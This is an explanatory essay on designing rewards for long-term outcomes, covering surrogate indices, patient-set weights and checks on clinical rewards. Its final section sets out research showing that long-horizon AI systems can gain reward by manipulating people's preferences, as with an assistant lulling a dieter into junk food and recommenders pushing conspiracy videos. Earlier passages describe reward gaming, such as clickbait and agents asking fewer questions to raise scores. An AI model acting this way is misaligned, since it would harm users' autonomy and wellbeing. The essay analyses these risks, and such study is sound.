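effect on the late outcome = sum of (treatment's effect on the measurement × measurement's link to the late outcome)

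Suppose a clinic tries a new dosing plan on randomly chosen dialysis patients for three months and wants to know how it will affect their days in hospital over the next two years. In older records, an additional gram of haemoglobin per decilitre goes with 2 fewer hospital days, and an additional 1,000 steps a day goes with 4 fewer. The plan raises haemoglobin by 0.5 grams but lowers walking by 500 steps a day:

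(0.5 × −2) + (−0.5 × −4) = −1 + 2 = 1 more day in hospital

A reward based on haemoglobin alone would favour the plan, but the index counts against it. Nobody had to choose the index's weights of 2 and 4 by judgement, but the index still depends on the choice of hospital days as the outcome, so a patient who cares most about having energy would need a different one.

The key assumption is surrogacy (Prentice's fourth criterion), which requires that the early measurements together capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. If the dosing plan also causes blood clots that affect neither haemoglobin nor walking in the first three months, the forecast will miss the resulting hospital days. The method also assumes that early measurements predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Researchers cannot test these assumptions until the experiment's late outcomes arrive.

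Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and forecast them using records from three other sites. Over the nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points.

| Data used from Riverside | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
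|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The effect faded over time, so the early average after 18 months was almost twice the true figure, while the index was close to it. But after three months, the index was less accurate than the simple average. The index's accurate forecast at 18 months also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same data are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

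Hidden differences between people can also distort the forecast. People with a lot of free time use a video service more this week and are more likely to be using it in six months. A change that keeps people watching longer this week doesn't give them more free time, so an index based on past users will exaggerate the change's lasting effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that short-term engagement can even rise while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the method to allow for such differences.

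Training a system on an index is riskier than using the index to judge an existing treatment, because training favors whatever raises the forecast. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on advertisements may predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Where late outcomes are available for training, a designer can instead use the forecast as a potential in reward shaping, so that its errors do not change which policy is best.

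### What online services have found

Netflix has published one of the largest checks of early forecasts. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used data from the first 14 days of each test to forecast its result after 63 days. The forecast and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

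That figure makes the method look better than it is, because most changes had no clear effect at either point. The forecast identified 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Of the changes the forecast selected, 79% also had a clear benefit after 63 days, and none had a clear harm. Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the missed improvements. Netflix would need to run about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to achieve the same gain, and it could run up to four times as many.

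Spotify has used forecasts of long-term listening to choose what to recommend. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), the reward is the number of days on which a person listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it, and the algorithm updates its forecast of that number each day. In simulated recommendations from 200 shows, based on real listening records, an algorithm that used only whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. The forecasting algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data immediately. Without a model fitted to earlier shows, though, it did only about as well as an algorithm that waited the full 60 days for each result.

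An earlier Spotify method, described in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), values a recommendation by the listening habit it may start. Leaving out the discount factor, the formula is roughly:

value = increase in the chance of listening today × (1 + additional days of listening that follow)

For example, recommending a news podcast might raise the chance of a listen by 10 percentage points, and that listen might lead to one more day of listening. Counting both days, the recommendation's value is 0.10 × 2 = 0.2. Recommending a history series might raise the chance by only 5 points but lead to nine more days, for a value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. This reward therefore favours the series, even though a reward for today's listening would favour the news podcast. The formula ignores some side effects, such as a bad recommendation making someone close the app. In a live test,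 the method substantially increased overall podcast listening, so it did not merely move listeners from one show to another.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies meant to raise a company's revenue over 18 months. Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not clearly beat the company's existing practice. A policy trained on a surrogate index performed similarly to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, although the comparison had little statistical power.

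For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often early and late results point in opposite directions. Most thought that such reversals were rare and that published accounts overstate them because they make interesting stories. Google has found that short-run effects usually have the same direction as long-run effects, and Microsoft found no experiment in which a clear effect later clearly reversed. The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, for instance, notification badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

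This evidence makes the reversals at YouTube and Facebook described earlier look less typical. But the experts agreed that reversals are more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality and attempts to get more money out of game players. In these areas, a company is especially likely to gain from changes that leave its users worse off, so a low average rate of reversal is only partly reassuring. Sigerson and colleagues also note that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large.

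The experts often preferred a simple forecast, such as the early value of the long-term measure itself, to a complicated index that nobody could explain. They also warned that a forecast that works for one kind of change may fail for another. For example, a company might find that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before. Their main recommendation was to run at least a few long experiments, because a company cannot check its forecasts without them.

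All these tests measured use or revenue. Accurately forecasting 60 days of listening solves the short-window problem, but listening can still be the wrong thing to measure for someone who wishes they listened less.

### Letting the person set the weights

Another remedy is to leave the trade-off open until the system knows who it is serving. The designer defines a separate reward for each goal, and the patient supplies the weights. With two goals and a weight w between 0 and 1, the total is:

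R = w × (reward for goal 1) + (1 − w) × (reward for goal 2)

Suppose a cancer patient can choose between two treatments. On scales from 0 to 100, the strong treatment scores 80 for controlling the disease and 30 for freedom from side effects. The mild treatment scores 55 and 70. If w is the weight on controlling the disease and 1 − w is the weight on freedom from side effects, the strong treatment totals 30 + 50w and the mild one totals 70 − 15w.

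| Weight on controlling the disease | Strong treatment | Mild treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50.0 | 64.0 | mild |
| 0.60 | 60.0 | 61.0 | mild |
| 0.65 | 62.5 | 60.3 | strong |
| 0.80 | 70.0 | 58.0 | strong |

The totals are equal when 65w = 40, so the choice changes at a weight of about 0.62. The patient only needs to know which side of 0.62 they are on. If their answers suggest a weight of about 0.9, those answers can be quite inconsistent without affecting the recommendation. Near 0.6, the same inconsistency could change it, so a doctor could use the calculation to see which patients need a longer conversation.

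Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy extended this idea to treatments that involve several decisions in a row. Each plan's total reward changes linearly with the weight. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and keeps every plan that is best for some weight, so a clinic can run it once and then look up the best plan for each patient.

A weighted sum cannot represent every preference. A third treatment that scored 66 for controlling the disease and 50 for freedom from side effects would never have the highest total, whatever the weight. Yet a patient who insists on at least 60 for the first goal and at least 45 for the second should choose it, because only this treatment meets both conditions. Some of the survey participants described earlier set limits of this kind.

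The predictions must also stay accurate when the weights change. Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, show why they may not. Researchers often tune a simplified model of a disease until it leads to good decisions under one reward. If that reward puts nearly all the weight on shrinking a tumour, the model may predict side effects badly without lowering its score. A patient who cares mainly about side effects would then get poor advice, even after the weights were corrected.

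Several simplified models may lead to equally good decisions under the original reward. Sharma and colleagues choose among them by their average performance across a range of weights. In two artificial problems and two health-care simulators, this made the model much more robust to new weights without reducing its performance on the original ones. The method needs an accurate simulator to learn from and experts who can say what range of weights is reasonable. It has not helped a real patient choose a treatment, and it does not reduce the difficulties of asking people what they want.

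### Checking a reward before use

Clinicians can find some faults in a trained policy by examining what it would do. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) looked for patients for whom a sepsis policy recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results. Clinicians then compared the simulated course of treatment with what had happened in hospital.

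The patient model overpredicted discharge. It predicted that some patients would go home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. It also favoured high vasopressor doses, possibly because it had few similar patients to learn from. These faults were in the patient model rather than the reward, but the reward made them matter, since a policy rewarded for survival will exploit any path to discharge that the model wrongly predicts.

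*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) studied systems that ask questions before choosing an action, and found that reinforcement learning sometimes improved their decisions and sometimes made them worse. A system could raise its average score by asking fewer questions or by choosing an aggressive action that suited most cases. The paper therefore recommends checks before training, including comparing the best single action for everyone with the best possible choice for each patient. If the two score almost the same, the system has little to learn by gathering information. Where training is worthwhile, the paper favours rewarding useful intermediate decisions over rewarding the final action alone.

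Clinicians can recognise implausible treatment, but they can't confirm that a reward matches what patients want. The test that Knox and colleagues used on driving rewards could help check this. Researchers would describe two possible outcomes to patients, such as a short life at home and a longer one in a nursing facility, and ask which is better. If the reward gives the higher total to the outcome most patients reject, its weights are wrong for them.

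Developers can also publish what they are optimising. Gilbert and colleagues proposed "reward reports", in which developers describe a learning system's objective and the reasons for it, and which they update as the system changes. In a report on the widely copied sepsis reward, developers would have to explain why lactate counts for so much more than organ failure. A hospital could then object before anyone used the policy.

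Researchers currently have little reason to do this work. *medR* points out that no guidelines exist for designing effective clinical rewards. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in clinical decisions. It calls for researchers to benchmark and publish rewards, and to get credit for them as contributions in their own right.

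Benchmarks would make it harder to copy a reward formula without examining it. But a benchmark needs its own measure of a good reward, and that measure can also be wrong. For example, the *medR* criterion wrongly favours patients whose condition does not change. A benchmark would be more useful if it included outcomes that patients had ranked.

### When a long horizon rewards changing the person

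All of these remedies treat a person's priorities as something to discover and then serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, object that priorities change, and that an AI system can change them. A system that optimizes for long-term reward may therefore earn the most by making people easier to satisfy.

In one example, a woman called Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health will satisfy her more than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of this result, though it would have horrified her at the start.

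To make the argument precise, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which the system's actions can alter. If the person judges each step as they are at that moment, the total over a horizon of H steps is:

total = R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + … + R(step H, judged by θ_H)

Suppose a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them, so he rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer and he rates each later one +100. The total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, which is more than the system gets by leaving him alone. If the system maximized reward over only one step, it would not show him the first one, because the reward for that step is −100.

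They prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the system can permanently change the person from one to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will change the person once the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes that actions have fully predictable effects.

Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait raises engagement now and damages trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. In another of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person costs 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore give the system a reason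 to influence the person, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove that reason.

#### Retraining a system that looks one step ahead

The same incentive can arise in a system that never plans. Many recommenders choose each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as the length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube worked this way in 2016. The company running such a recommender then retrains the predictor on new data and repeats the process.

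Suppose a recommender system chooses only the next video, using a predictor of how long the session will last. Sessions last 25 minutes on average if they start with an ordinary video and 20 minutes if they start with a conspiracy video, because the ordinary videos that follow seem dull. The system therefore starts new viewers on ordinary videos. It also learns that people who already like conspiracy videos watch for longer when they get more of them, so it gives them more. Sessions that start with a conspiracy video now last 40 minutes on average. At the next retraining the predictor learns this new figure, and the system starts recommending conspiracy videos to everyone.

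This loop is a standard reinforcement learning method called policy iteration. Retraining estimates the long-term value of each choice under the current policy, and picking the choice with the highest estimate produces a better policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating these two steps leads to the policy that is best for the long-term measure. That policy includes any influence on users that raises the measure. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* makes a similar point about its own method, although Spotify's researchers made only one update.

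The argument depends on conditions that real services may not meet. The predictions have to be accurate, some viewers must still try videos the system does not yet recommend, and people's behaviour must not shift too much for other reasons. Services also filter and reorder recommendations, for example to add variety. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how far this weakens the effect. Their examples prove that the incentive can exist but do not show that a particular service has followed it.

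The incentive to manipulate ratings is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. Persuasion cannot change whether a patient survived or whether a customer's television supports 8K, so ratings given after such results are hard to manipulate. Satisfaction, listening habits and a patient's view of whether treatment was worthwhile depend on judgements the system may be able to alter.

#### Whose judgement to use

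According to Carroll and colleagues, the view that changing people is fine if they really are happier afterwards assumes that we can compare scores the same person gives in different states of mind. In their example, this assumption leads to an odd result. A person in their usual state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. After being influenced, they give inaction 25 and influence 20. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states, but a system that maximizes the total score will keep influencing them, because it then collects about 20 points per step instead of 5.

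Another reply is to use only the preferences a person had at the start. This would protect Bob, but it could hold people to views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial wishes might reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought. Relying on initial preferences can even lead to change the person regrets. A man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet may become one with the system's encouragement and then be miserable.

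Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | rewards making them easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | ignores their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The person at the next step only | allows clickbait and flattery |
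| The person they would have become without the system | gives up on helping them improve beyond that, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | may allow little beyond doing nothing |
| One state of mind that the designer considers right | requires the designer to choose it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach | often allows only doing nothing |

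The last objective is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if the person would prefer it to having no system, whichever state of mind they were in. It then rules out a permitted policy if another would be better for one state of mind and no worse for the rest. The system can still have some influence under this objective. For example, someone who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher might think, before and after either choice, that staying undecided is the worst result. The system could then encourage either career.

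For Bob and the would-be poet, the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should consider whether to build a system at all if it has no action that all of a person's possible selves would accept.
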